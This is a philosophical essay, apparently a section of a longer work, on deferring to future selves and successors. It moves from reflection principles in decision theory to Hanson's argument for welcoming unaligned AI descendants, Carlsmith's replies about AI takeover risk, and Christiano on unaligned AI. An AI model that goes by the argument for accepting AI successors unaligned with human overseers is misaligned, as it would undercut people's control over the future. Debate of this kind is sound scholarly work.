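In one of Briggs's cases, which is especially close to Ruth's, an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors think people can properly choose what to believe. He expects that studying there would make him 90% confident that God exists. He might think the university would ruin his standards, make him sensitive to evidence he now misses, or do some of each. How far he should move towards belief today depends on which of these he thinks would happen. Ruth could take any of these views of the next thirty years, and how far she should change now likewise depends on which she takes.

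### Hoping that one had chosen differently

Reflection for desires can fail even when nobody loses their judgement or changes their values. In the blog post *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz describes Mary, who can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance of the same prize. The expected value is $499 if she buys and 10 cents if she doesn't, so she should buy.

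Mary later forgets whether she bought a ticket, and then learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then have $1,000 instead of $999 if she won, and would have saved a dollar if she lost. She can foresee this when she buys the ticket. If she is confident that she will buy it, her average future desire for not having bought one is worth about $500, while her present desire for not buying is worth close to nothing. So she violates Arntzenius's principle without making any mistake.

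Schwarz thinks that a conditional version, closer to van Fraassen's, survives the example. It considers each later strength of desire separately:

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x

If Mary will value not having bought a ticket at $1,000, she must have won. Winning without a ticket is worth $1,000 to her today as well. This version also assumes that her desires will change only in response to evidence, not because of what Schwarz calls "knocks on the head".

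Later in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz explains the failure by saying that people who prefer A to B might mean either that A would be better news or that A is the better choice. Once Mary knows that she won, it would be good news that she hadn't spent the dollar. But she has no reason to think that not buying was the better choice, because without a ticket she would almost certainly have lost. Schwarz still finds it highly plausible that if one option would be the better choice whatever the answer to some question, a person should choose it without waiting for the answer.

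So when the envoy predicts that Ruth will be glad, he may be predicting only that she will be glad at the news of what happened, not that she will judge the occupation to have been the right choice.

### A pill that changes values

The envoy could avoid the problem of Mary's ticket if he had a pill that changed Ruth's values. After taking it, she would judge that taking it was the better choice. Suppose Ruth now scores a gift to malaria prevention at 4 and a gift to the farmed-animal charity at 6, and the pill would change those scores to 10 and 0. She knows everything about the pill, and it doesn't damage her memory or her ability to reason.

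The later Ruth would differ from Arntzenius's friend in both the ways that matter. He has learned something and has the same utilities as the person he advises, while she would have different utilities from the present Ruth and would have learned only that she swallowed a pill. The conditional principle would require Ruth to score the gift to malaria prevention at 10 on the supposition that she will do so later. But she learns from that supposition only that she will take the pill, which has no bearing on what children or hens are owed. Applied to scores, Briggs's correction would remove all six added points and leave Ruth at her original 4.

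Ruth's pill would make her give her money to sick children. It might even improve her values, but she couldn't use her later approval to find out whether it had. Deferring to later approval can therefore fail even when the new values aren't bad. This is harder to see in the more extreme case of Gandhi's pill, which might suggest that deference fails only because murder is wrong.

Most changes in real life are partly like a pill and partly like new evidence. If Ruth expects that in thirty years she will score the gift to malaria prevention at 7, and thinks about a third of the increase will come from what she learns, she has a reason to score it at about 5 now. She has no reason to score it higher just because she can predict the 7.

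### Being glad later because of an attachment

A person's later gladness about a change may be entirely reasonable, and not caused by a mistake or a drug. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that it may still give her no reason to accept the change now.

Harman begins with a case in which the reasoning works. She is deciding whether to work on a paper this evening or go to a film. If she works on the paper, she will be glad tomorrow, so she should do it. Then she considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, but it seems wrong to conclude that she should have a baby now. A pregnant woman could reason in the same way that she shouldn't have an abortion, because she would love the child. Parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can choose whether to give him a cochlear implant. If they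 don't, his deafness will shape his character and friendships, and they will love the man he becomes and be glad they left him as he was. Harman thinks it would be a mistake for them to infer that they should refuse the implant.

She suggests that the reasoning depends on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that she will then be no worse at judging facts or values. The principle already excludes Ulysses and people who take drugs that warp their judgement.

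Harman doesn't think the principle can be saved by saying that the mother's love has clouded her judgement. The mother may see quite clearly that it would have been better to wait, since she would have been more mature and would have loved another child just as much. She still prefers the world that contains her actual child, and Harman finds this preference entirely reasonable. The same preference would be unreasonable for the girl of fourteen, because she doesn't yet love anyone who would fail to exist if she waited.

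This is why Harman thinks a reflection principle might hold for beliefs but not for desires. Beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change between now and later. A preference can be reasonable without aiming at what is best, and it may depend on an attachment that the person hasn't formed yet.

The girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits and has a son at twenty-five, she will be glad she waited. But this isn't enough to answer the argument for having the baby now, because people often think that when they would be glad either way, both choices are reasonable, and Harman denies that having the baby now is reasonable for the girl. Nor should a person choose the option that would make her gladder. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely keep her family going. If she has a fifth child, they will all be considerably worse off, but she will find it unbearable to imagine that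 child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent.

The case of Harman's paper is different. Working on it really is better, and tomorrow she will see that, so the same fact explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. Her later gladness is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, that she should do the work. It isn't evidence if she knows it would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

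Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a man called Fernando, whose position is close to Ruth's. His pension scheme lets him make a binding promise to give 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. On Harman's account, the older Fernando might be perfectly reasonable, and the younger one could still have no reason to keep the money available for him. If Ruth at sixty-five wants to spend her savings on a grandchild, that may be because she has come to love the grandchild, not because she has learned anything new about hens.

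In a footnote, Harman credits Philip Pettit with the objection that her cases refute the principle only for preferences that depend on whom a person loves. She answers that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a restricted version. This seems too quick, because Arntzenius's friend gives a separate argument for trusting a later self who has only learned more, and Harman's cases don't affect that argument. Her cases do apply to the envoy, since Ruth would come to love people who wouldn't exist without the occupation.

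### Which possible futures to consult

Parents often justify a decision by what the child will think of it later. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, calls this "You'll be glad I did it" reasoning and tests it on a story about a family of French clowns. An old man recalled on television that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs to make him walk comically. The son was glad of it, as his father could have predicted, but breaking his legs was still obviously wrong.

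Howard rejects Harman's assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and thinks Stevie's parents might be right to refuse the implant. But she agrees that they can't justify refusing by predicting that they will be glad they did, and she thinks the same kind of argument for the implant would be just as bad. These arguments all rely only on the attitudes that would follow from one choice, but later attitudes can help to justify a decision only if one considers all the relevant possible futures. The clown's father should also have asked what a son with unbroken legs would think, and that son would hardly have wished for the injury.

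Harman considers a principle that would meet this demand. On this principle, a person should do something if she will reasonably be glad she did it and would reasonably regret not having done it. Harman's own cases don't refute the principle, because the fourteen-year-old girl would be glad either way. Harman leaves open whether it is true, since reasonable aversions might distort preferences as attachments do.

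An agent can also regret her choice in both futures. Pettigrew's Cheragh wants to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had. She therefore can't use either regret to decide what to do.

By the same comparison, the envoy's forecast gives Ruth little reason to accept the occupation. If his country occupies hers, she may be glad in thirty years because she has made friends among the settlers. But she will presumably also be glad if it doesn't, and be fond of people the occupation would have driven away.

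### Futures that nobody can assess beforehand

Ruth may be unable to consult her possible futures as thoroughly as Howard would like. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, describes experiences that teach a person what something is like, which she could have learned only by going through it, and that also change what she most cares about. Paul's fanciful example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love the life, but that no human can understand its value. You can't judge from their testimony what it would be like for you, and you might suspect that the bite has changed what they want. Having a first child can present the same difficulty.

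The change may be for the worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war leaves some people much kinder and others much harsher. The change can also be gradual, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance, having coffee with them and going on to dinner are steps that don't transform anyone individually.

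Paul's argument gives a person less reason to rely on her present values in such choices. If Ruth has never had a child, her present low score for parenthood may be little more than a guess. But this doesn't mean she should defer to the values of the mother she would become, whose feelings she can't imagine either. Paul writes that decisions about these experiences are "the path we take to discovering who we'll become". Someone who wants to make that discovery has a reason to have the child, but that reason comes from a present desire.

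Callard's aspirant, such as someone learning fine cooking, knows more about the change ahead of her, because she already sees some value in what she pursues. In a similar case from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness in everything and can't understand why his friends spend their time joking. Yet he would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail, and expects that spending more time with her will make him so.

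Giang can act on the little value he already sees in Gail's way of living without accepting now everything his later self will think. Each month with her gives him more to judge by, and if he finds her jokes cruel, he can stop. A pill that made him frivolous overnight would give him no chance to judge or stop. Aspiration lets a person act on a later outlook before she fully shares it, but only once she has begun to see some value in it. Ruth doesn't want to stop caring about hens. But she might aspire to understand better what people owe to animals and to children, and she could then accept losing her concern for hens if that understanding led to it.

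### Giving later selves a share of the decision

*The Desire Machine* describes a dilemma for anyone who judges changes of desire by desires alone. If people judge them by the desires they have beforehand, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including the changes that come with growing up. If they judge by the desires they have afterwards, they should enter a machine that makes them want whatever happens. They would come out contented and never again try to improve anything.

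Pettigrew avoids having to choose between the two standards. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he proposes that a person with changing values think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the collective and will later hand that power on. Because its decisions affect the future selves, it must give their values some weight, though perhaps it may give its own a bit more. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

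Suppose Ruth is thinking of emigrating. Pettigrew mentions research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values come to fit those of their new society. Judged by her present values, life abroad scores 4. Judged by the values she would acquire there, it scores 9. If she stays at home her values won't change, and her present and later selves both give that life 6. Let w be the weight of the later self and 1 − w the weight of the present one. Emigrating then scores

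4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

Staying scores 6 whatever weight w the later self gets. Ruth should emigrate only if 4 + 5w is more than 6, so w must be above 0.4. Emigrating scores 6.5 with equal weights, but only 5.5 if w is 0.3.

The threshold depends heavily on what the later selves would think. In the table, Ruth's present scores stay at 4 for emigrating and 6 for staying.

| Later score if she emigrates | Later score if she stays | Emigrating wins if w is above |
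|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 9 | never |
| 100 | 6 | 0.02 |

The second and third rows apply Howard's advice. If Ruth would also grow fonder of her life at home, that fondness counts in favour of staying. If she would be equally happy with either life afterwards, the later scores cancel out and the choice depends on her present preference. Pettigrew's example of Deborah is similar. She has a virus that would give a baby conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, and she could avoid the risk by waiting three months. She would love whichever child she had, so her love for a child conceived now gives her no reason not to wait.

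In the last row, the new country makes people wildly enthusiastic about it. Giving Ruth's later self a weight of just over 2% would then be enough to favor moving abroad. A fixed weight therefore can't rule out entering the desire machine unless the weight is zero or later selves' scores are capped.

The sum also works only if the two selves' scores are comparable, just as scores on different moral views must be. Arntzenius warns that comparisons of desire across time may make no sense. If the emigrant's 9 were worth only 5 on Ruth's scale, emigrating could never score more than 5, and no weight would be high enough.

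### What could fix the weight

According to the University of Bristol's account of Pettigrew's project, he models his averaging on how people combine climate scientists' judgements about future sea level. The scientists are estimating the same quantity, so it makes sense to give more weight to the better ones. If Ruth's selves are likewise estimating what is valuable, the later self's weight, w, could reflect how reliable it is compared with the present one. A self changed by a pill would get no weight, because it would have nothing to contribute, while one that had lived and thought for thirty years might get a lot. But if each self is only reporting what it wants, w can't be set by reliability.

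Pettigrew's own argument appeals to something like a moral duty. The older Ruth will have to live with the decision, so it seems unfair to ignore her. This is a strong reason to care whether she will be happy, but a weaker reason to give her values weight in the decision. Parents should care a great deal about their child's happiness without giving weight to the child's enthusiasm for sweets when they choose what the family eats. Giving weight to the older Ruth's values could also count her contentment twice, because Ruth's present score of 4 may already allow for her being contented abroad, and the 9 may consist mostly of that contentment.

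Weighting each self by how long it lasts would be easy, but if Ruth would live abroad for forty years and needs a month to decide, her later self would get nearly all the weight. People who expected a permanent change would then almost always have to choose by their later values, which raises the problem of the machine again.

Duties to past selves raise the same kind of question. Suppose Ruth has savings because her younger self went without holidays for ten years to help animals, and that self would score emigrating at 2 and staying at 8. If the past self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two selves get 0.4 each, emigrating scores 5.6 and staying scores 6.4. Without the past self, equal weights favoured emigrating. Pettigrew admits that the obligations he describes leave "a lot of wiggle room", and in this example they permit either choice.

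*The Desire Machine* proposes to judge the desires themselves. It compares desire with fear, which fits its object only if the object could harm you. A desire fits its object if the object is good, though what is good may differ between creatures, as dog food is good for a dog. Satisfying a desire then adds more to a person's well-being the better the desire fits. This explains what is wrong with the machine. People who came out of it would want every injustice that happened, but those desires would fit their objects badly, so satisfying them would add less to their well-being. But to set the weight, Ruth would need to know how fitting it is to care about hens, and she was unsure of that to begin with.

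Ruth could instead give the later woman's approval more weight the more of her present life that woman would carry on. The approval of an emigrant who kept up her friendships and still argued about what animals are owed would then count for more than that of one who had forgotten the question. By that measure, a granddaughter who took up Ruth's work might deserve more of a say than an older Ruth who had been changed by a pill.

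## Identifying with descendants

The second argument for welcoming successors is that they come from us, so we should be on their side whether or not they are wiser. Ruth might likewise support a granddaughter whose opinions she finds silly. The argument depends on what makes one person the continuation of another, which can be disputed even for Ruth and her own later self.

### The Russian nobleman

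In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the man now asking can't release her from it.

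Parfit thinks she can reasonably see it this way. He holds that what matters in survival is mainly psychological. Memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits connect a person at one time with a person at another. When few of these connections are left, it can make sense to speak of an earlier and a later self, although there has only been one human being.

The young nobleman identifies with people who share his ideals. He is closer by that standard to a foreign socialist he has never met than to the man he will become. A court would treat the middle-aged man as the same person because he developed from the young one, whatever he now thinks about land. Identity can therefore be based on shared values or on descent, and a successor can have either without the other.

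If shared values were the only kind of identity that counted, Ruth at fifteen would have ceased to exist, whereas Ruth thinks that she grew up and learned something. The nobleman could avoid this result by including among his ideals a wish to be right about what he owes the peasants, since a good argument could then change his mind without ending his existence. He also does not seem to apply his standard to everything, since he would surely be afraid for himself if he learned that the middle-aged man would be tortured.

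The second route relies on two claims, that successors are our continuation and that the success of our continuation is our success. Descent alone makes the first claim true. But the second claim is most plausible when successors carry on something we care about, and the nobleman rejects it in the case of a man who is unquestionably descended from him.

People also identify with someone more readily when looking back than when looking forward. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, Hanson describes a classroom example in which a machine scans a traveller's atoms, discards them and builds a copy elsewhere. People split about evenly on whether the person who comes out will be them, but when they imagine having just stepped out, they all agree that they are the person who went in. Callard replies that this makes sense because people know much more when they look back. In any case, our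 descendants would probably think of themselves as our continuation however much they had changed, so their saying so would give us no reason to agree.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson has developed the second route most fully, in defence of future artificial minds. His argument has four steps:

1. Human values have changed greatly over the generations.
2. They will change greatly again, and faster, even if nobody builds artificial minds.
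3. Artificial minds will inherit much of human culture, so they will also be our descendants.
4. So favouring our own generation over these strange descendants is partiality.

In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told Mowshowitz that many modern habits would trouble people from the ancient world. We no longer worship their gods, respect family lineages or defer to elders, and we care more about romance than about family devotion. Mowshowitz answers that much ancient worship was a practical exchange. A Greek who found that sacrifices to Apollo brought no benefits might give them up without feeling he had lost anything. Hanson doubts that this explains attitudes to marriage, war or death, which most people don't hold for practical reasons.

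*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* addresses the second step. Hanson argues that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the rate of technology and the economy, and that this rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, the thirty years before Ruth turns sixty-five would bring as much change as 1,500 years do now. Hanson concludes that our descendants will be "unaligned" with us even without AI, and that some of them may be more powerful than us while we are still alive.

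For the third step, Hanson broadens the idea of a gene in Quillette, defining a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. He thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AI systems many of these cultural traits, and he expects the systems to pass them on when they help build their successors.

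In the fourth step, Hanson explains why people disagree with him. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after he had discussed the subject with many people, suggests that the best single explanation of their differences is how partial they feel towards humans over AI. In his Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes fear of AI partly to prejudice against minds made of metal and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

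Hanson compares favouring human descendants over artificial ones to stopping anyone from leaving Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stay. Nobody lives in space yet, so a person on Earth has no general evolutionary reason to favour one kind of descendant over the other, though each group may have reason to favour its own side once both exist. Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space, and this exception may cover a lot of people. If Ruth expects artificial minds to care less about animals than her human descendants would, she has a similar reason to favour the human ones, even if she doesn't dislike artificial minds.

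The comparison also depends on a clear line between descendants and rivals. Hanson thinks evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. But he also predicts that change will soon be fast enough for strange and powerful descendants to live alongside us, which would make them rivals as well as descendants.

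Carlsmith reconstructs the charge of partiality differently. In his version, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. Carlsmith replies that if either belief is true, the fear isn't arbitrary. It would be reasonable to keep power from a neighbour who likes killing, even if one tolerated his other differences.

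So the charge depends on how similar artificial minds will be to us, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued this point well enough. A system could learn to do human jobs without acquiring values much like human ones. Laws and social pressure may also stop protecting people if AIs hold most of the hard power. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay defends another part of Hanson's view, that AIs won't necessarily unite against humans. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little sense of themselves as a group and want different things. Similar divisions among AIs would make an organised takeover less likely, but divided AIs could still leave people with a future they thought worthless.

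### What natural selection favours

Hanson writes in Quillette that fighting one's descendants because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake", and that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation. But selection doesn't approve or disapprove of anything. Some inherited tendencies spread and others die out, which may explain why people love their children, but it doesn't follow that people should do whatever would spread their traits. A couple who decide not to have children are making an evolutionary mistake in the same sense, and this gives them no reason to change their minds.

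Hanson (2016) has a better reply, which concerns influence. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* compares affecting the distant future to standing in a river and trying to affect someone miles downstream, when the river soon absorbs most splashes. Similarly, if someone opens a new sandwich shop in a city, another may close, so the number of shops stays the same. For billions of years, having offspring who have offspring of their own has been by far the most common way to affect the distant future, and Hanson infers that it works fairly well.

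This could be good advice about means, but Ruth would still have to ask what she wanted the influence for. Suppose her descendants settle a thousand planets and cover them with chicken farms. She would have more influence than almost anyone now alive, but nearly all of it would be harmful by her present values. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson also appeals to influence, warning that a civilisation clinging to its legacy values would slowly rot and lose influence relative to its potential. A person who cares about those values for their own sake might accept some loss of influence to keep them.

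### How much a descendant inherits

Critics object that AIs have no human DNA and are descendants only metaphorically. Hanson answers in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means the word literally. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar future things it causes, which tend to cause more things like themselves. He accepts that by this definition a pebble has descendants if it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, and so does a novelist whose book leads others to write similar novels. These lines of descent are less valuable because the pebbles soon stop and novels depend on people to reproduce them.

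Descent in this sense comes in degrees, and Hanson thinks the support descendants deserve does too. In his view, the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem most likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs are likely to do well by this standard. But his opponents think AIs may fail the condition about harm, because they fear AIs will kill or displace our human descendants.

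The first condition also counts against some human descendants. On average, a grandchild inherits a quarter of Ruth's DNA, and a descendant ten generations away inherits about a thousandth. An artificial mind made by scanning Ruth's brain, which Hanson calls an em, would have none of her DNA but would start with her memories, habits and concern for hens. Whether judged by descent or by shared values, it would have a stronger claim to be her continuation than a distant descendant would. In the 2016 essay, Hanson argues that people today could have more influence on the distant future if ems came first and other robots replaced them later, because more of today's social arrangements would survive each change. An AI built without copying any particular person would be less closely related to her.

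Hanson's definition also weakens the contrast between descent and shared values, because it requires similarity and a culture consists partly of values. If artificial minds inherit most of our values, Ruth can welcome them because they care about what she cares about. If they inherit few, they are poor descendants by Hanson's own measure. Descent doesn't add much to the argument in either case.

Hanson could answer that successors most need to inherit our debates, rather than one side's conclusions. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson tells Grace that people have always argued about Plato and Aristotle, and that AIs will continue such debates and truly care about them. This kind of inheritance is attractive for someone as unsure as Ruth, who might accept a successor that disagreed with her about hens but still thought the question worth arguing about. Grace doubts that present systems do more than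 briefly pretend to care.

### Genes, culture and other lineages

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson conflates different kinds of inheritance. A person carries several lineages, including DNA, ideas and habits that spread by copying, and gut bacteria, each with its own descendants and generations. Artificial minds would inherit our ideas and habits but not our DNA. The post therefore interprets human resistance to them as one lineage's reaction to competition from another, rather than as an evolutionary mistake.

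Which young a creature has an evolutionary reason to favour depends on what is inherited and how. If a group of birds adopted chicks at random from the whole species and raised them well, they would have many "descendants" in the sense of young they had brought up. But selection wouldn't favour the habit of adopting, because most of the chicks wouldn't inherit it. The habit might spread if it passed by imitation instead of DNA.

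Hanson replies that culture has long been the more important lineage for humans, and that encoding behaviour in DNA was never going to last forever. Even if he is right about the history, a person doesn't have to side with the stronger lineage. Adoptive parents care little that their child has none of their DNA, and few people who lost their family would be consoled to learn that their favourite songs will survive. In both cases people seem to care about particular people or ways of life, rather than about either lineage for its own sake.

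### If the default future is bad

Hanson claims that human values will change beyond recognition with or without AI. Carlsmith argues that even if Hanson is right, this isn't a reason to accept artificial minds whose values are just as foreign. If the future will be worthless by our standards unless someone steers it, people who want it to have value have more reason to steer the values of both humans and AIs.

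Suppose Ruth gives a score of 100 to a future she would endorse after reflection. She had assumed that humans left to themselves would produce a future worth 80, and AIs one worth 5. Hanson convinces her that the human future would also be worth 5. She then has no reason to prefer human successors to artificial ones, which is what he wanted to show. But the possible gain from changing what human successors value has risen from 20 to 95. Taken far enough, this reasoning leads back to the regress in which an agent trusts nobody else with the future.

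Hanson often reminds people that they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't stop values from changing. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of whatever produced them, even creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible. He thinks the first question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily argue that the Greeks would have come to approve, because he denies that reason had much to do with the changes. On his account, they might have remained horrified after hearing everything we could say. If so, it is hard to see why their example should make anyone more relaxed about the future.

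In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson also doubts that reducing the risk of change is feasible or fair. If he is right about feasibility, that affects what Ruth should do, but the future she couldn't prevent would be just as bad. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, trying to secure the extra 95 points would be worth about a tenth of a point, and she might do better to spend her money on hens now.

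Hanson's appeal to fairness is harder to dismiss. He asks why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, since we do, and parents let their children choose some things for themselves. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never exists. So controlling who comes into being is different from controlling people who already exist. Carlsmith is still uneasy about the first kind of control, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the unease. He adds that a person can steer the future without fixing her present opinions forever, since she may want to leave room for moral progress she would endorse.

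### Hanson on cultural drift

In his more recent work, Hanson worries that culture is changing in the wrong way. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change that selection no longer keeps in check, whereas value drift can happen whether or not selection is at work. In a 2024 talk, summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he argued that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last few hundred years, many separate cultures have merged into a few, so most change now happens within cultures. Famine and war also destroy fewer of the cultures that go wrong. A large culture can therefore adopt harmful norms without a rival replacing it, and Hanson thinks falling fertility is the clearest sign of this.

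*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he deeply loves his culture but now sees it as broken. He writes that he will stay loyal to the people he loves but "can't stay loyal" to the culture or its main norms.

If he wants some lineage of ours to last and spread, this can be reconciled with his advice to indulge strange descendants. Artificial minds may last and spread, while a culture whose members have too few children will not. The title of his interview on the podcast The Trajectory, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, expresses the same standard. But he is then judging successors by something he values now, as Ruth does when she asks whether they will care about hens. His standard is unusual in allowing almost any other value to change, and people who don't share it need some other reason to accept the result.

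The example of the families who spread a moral view by having more children showed that adaptive values needn't be good. Hanson grants in Minds Almost Meeting that competition could remove things we treasure. He mentions Bostrom's worry that it might even eliminate consciousness, leaving a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. But he argues that stories, love and music all arose through competition, and that many of them may therefore still be useful. Callard objects that a trait that arose through competition may not be competitive now, and that many bad things arose that way too.

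The critic who separated the lineages disputes this diagnosis in another post on the same blog, *The demographic transition revisited*. In biology, drift means change without selection, but the post attributes low fertility to competition between ideas and genes for people's resources. People once got most of their ideas from their families, so those ideas spread when the family had children. People now get many ideas from strangers, so an idea can spread by taking up time and money that would have gone to raising a child. If this is right, a culture may be highly adaptive for its ideas even when it is disastrous for the people who hold them. The extreme case would be an artificial civilisation that inherited the ideas and outlived the people.

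### Caring about the chain of generations

People can care about their descendants without accepting whatever those descendants become. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses the example of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more babies are born. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler thinks much of what people do would come to seem pointless. They would have less reason to look for cures that would take decades to find, or to add to a tradition that is about to end. He suggests that the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us in some ways than our own.

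Callard finds the example horrifying, but in *Minds Almost Meeting* she worries that it makes humanity a pyramid scheme. If each generation's life has meaning only because of the next, the last generation's life has none, and then neither does anyone else's. Hanson thinks this exaggerates the dependence. He compares the last generation to colonists on Mars who watch an asteroid destroy Earth. They would grieve a huge loss, but he expects they would go on, and perhaps take their lives more seriously. People can find their lives valuable now and also want to belong to a long history.

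Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), argues that much of our reason for concern comes from what we already value. Valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so someone who loves a kind of music, a language or a field of science has a reason to want there to be future people who will carry it on. On this account, Ruth wants there to be descendants partly because of the things she hopes they will value too, rather than first deciding that they matter and then putting up with their values. Successors who cared about none of those things would do little to relieve the dread of the childless world, whoever their ancestors were.

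Scheffler draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argues in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something a little more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a painting is worth 10 and the reason to keep it is worth another 2. A museum shouldn't destroy it to make room for a painting worth 11, but might for one worth 15. Cohen also distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of one's own history with it. A visitor could value the painting in the first way, but only someone who grew up with it could value it in the second.

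Applied to humanity, Cohen's view would mean that having slightly better successors would not be enough reason to replace us. The second route treats ties to successors as a reason to welcome them, while Cohen treats attachment to what exists as a reason to keep it. But his view doesn't require keeping everything. Cohen was a socialist and did not want to conserve injustice, and Ruth could be conservative about her language and its literature without wanting to keep any chicken farms. She would still have to judge which existing things are valuable, and she might be wrong.

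### Preferring one's own kind

Some people reject replacement by artificial minds without relying on any theory of value. They prefer humans because they are human, just as they prefer their own family to strangers with the same qualities. No decent parent would let someone kill or sterilise her children so that kinder and cleverer ones could take their place, and she wouldn't have to prove that her children were the best available. These people say they can likewise admit that an artificial civilisation might contain more happiness and still prefer the human one.

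This preference is openly partial, which makes Hanson's charge less damaging. Hanson shares some of it. When Callard asks him in Minds Almost Meeting whether he feels any allegiance to humanity over aliens, who share no ancestry with us, he says "Of course!", though he isn't sure how strong it is. The philosopher Bernard Williams also defended loyalty to humans. But the choice of group needs defending, since racists also say they prefer their own kind. Carlsmith notes that people usually explain what is wrong with racism by pointing to something racists ignore, such as common humanity or the capacity to feel. A person who prefers humans makes the same mistake if she gives no weight to the suffering of artificial minds, but she needn't do that if she only wants humanity to continue alongside them.

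A preference also isn't justified just because it is innate. People may be born with a wish to hurt their rivals, and better people try to overcome it. The usual reply is that a preference for one's own kind does less harm and that most people still endorse it on reflection. This is probably true when the choice is between having human grandchildren and having none, but it is less clear when keeping the future human would exclude vast numbers of artificial minds who would have enjoyed their lives.

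The comparison with a family is strongest for people who already exist. A mother loves her daughter as a particular person, but she can't love a descendant who will be born in 500 years. Her concern for that descendant may rest on a hope that each generation will love the next. This could explain why many people who reject replacement accept slow change. Humans descend from apes very unlike us, and hardly anyone regrets it. But those apes would have had good reason to object if another species had peacefully sterilised them and taken over the planet.

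Suppose each generation chooses a few alterations to its children's genes or minds, loves the children and approves of the result. After enough generations, the descendants might be no more like Ruth than the artificial minds she refused to make way for. As with Gandhi's pills, each generation's approval of the next step wouldn't show that Ruth would approve of the final result. But she would have lost less along the way, because no generation would have had to disappear to make room for the next.

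## Accepting alien successors by a rule of reciprocity

An alien civilisation shares no ancestors with Ruth and may be no wiser than she is. She could still have a reason to let it use the stars that humans would otherwise have used, if she would want it to do the same for humans were the roles reversed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano explores this idea in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He asks whether it could ever be reasonable to hand the universe to an unaligned AI, meaning one that does not try to do what the people in charge of it want. His main example is a civilisation of aliens who evolved in a simulated world, which is an AI only in the sense that it runs on computers.

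### Moral concern and control

Christiano distinguishes whether a mind deserves moral concern, for example because it can suffer, from whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. Ruth thinks that hens deserve concern, but she wouldn't let them decide how to run the country. She could, however, be glad for a machine that felt nothing to succeed if it wanted a world full of happy people and animals.

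Christiano worries that compassionate people will go from arguing for the welfare of AI systems to arguing that these systems should do whatever they choose. Companies may also learn to make systems seem so sympathetic that anyone who objected to giving them power would look like a monster. People who welcome artificial successors tend to compare them to children. He thinks one could just as fairly compare them to corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximising some strange equivalent of profit. He considers neither comparison accurate.

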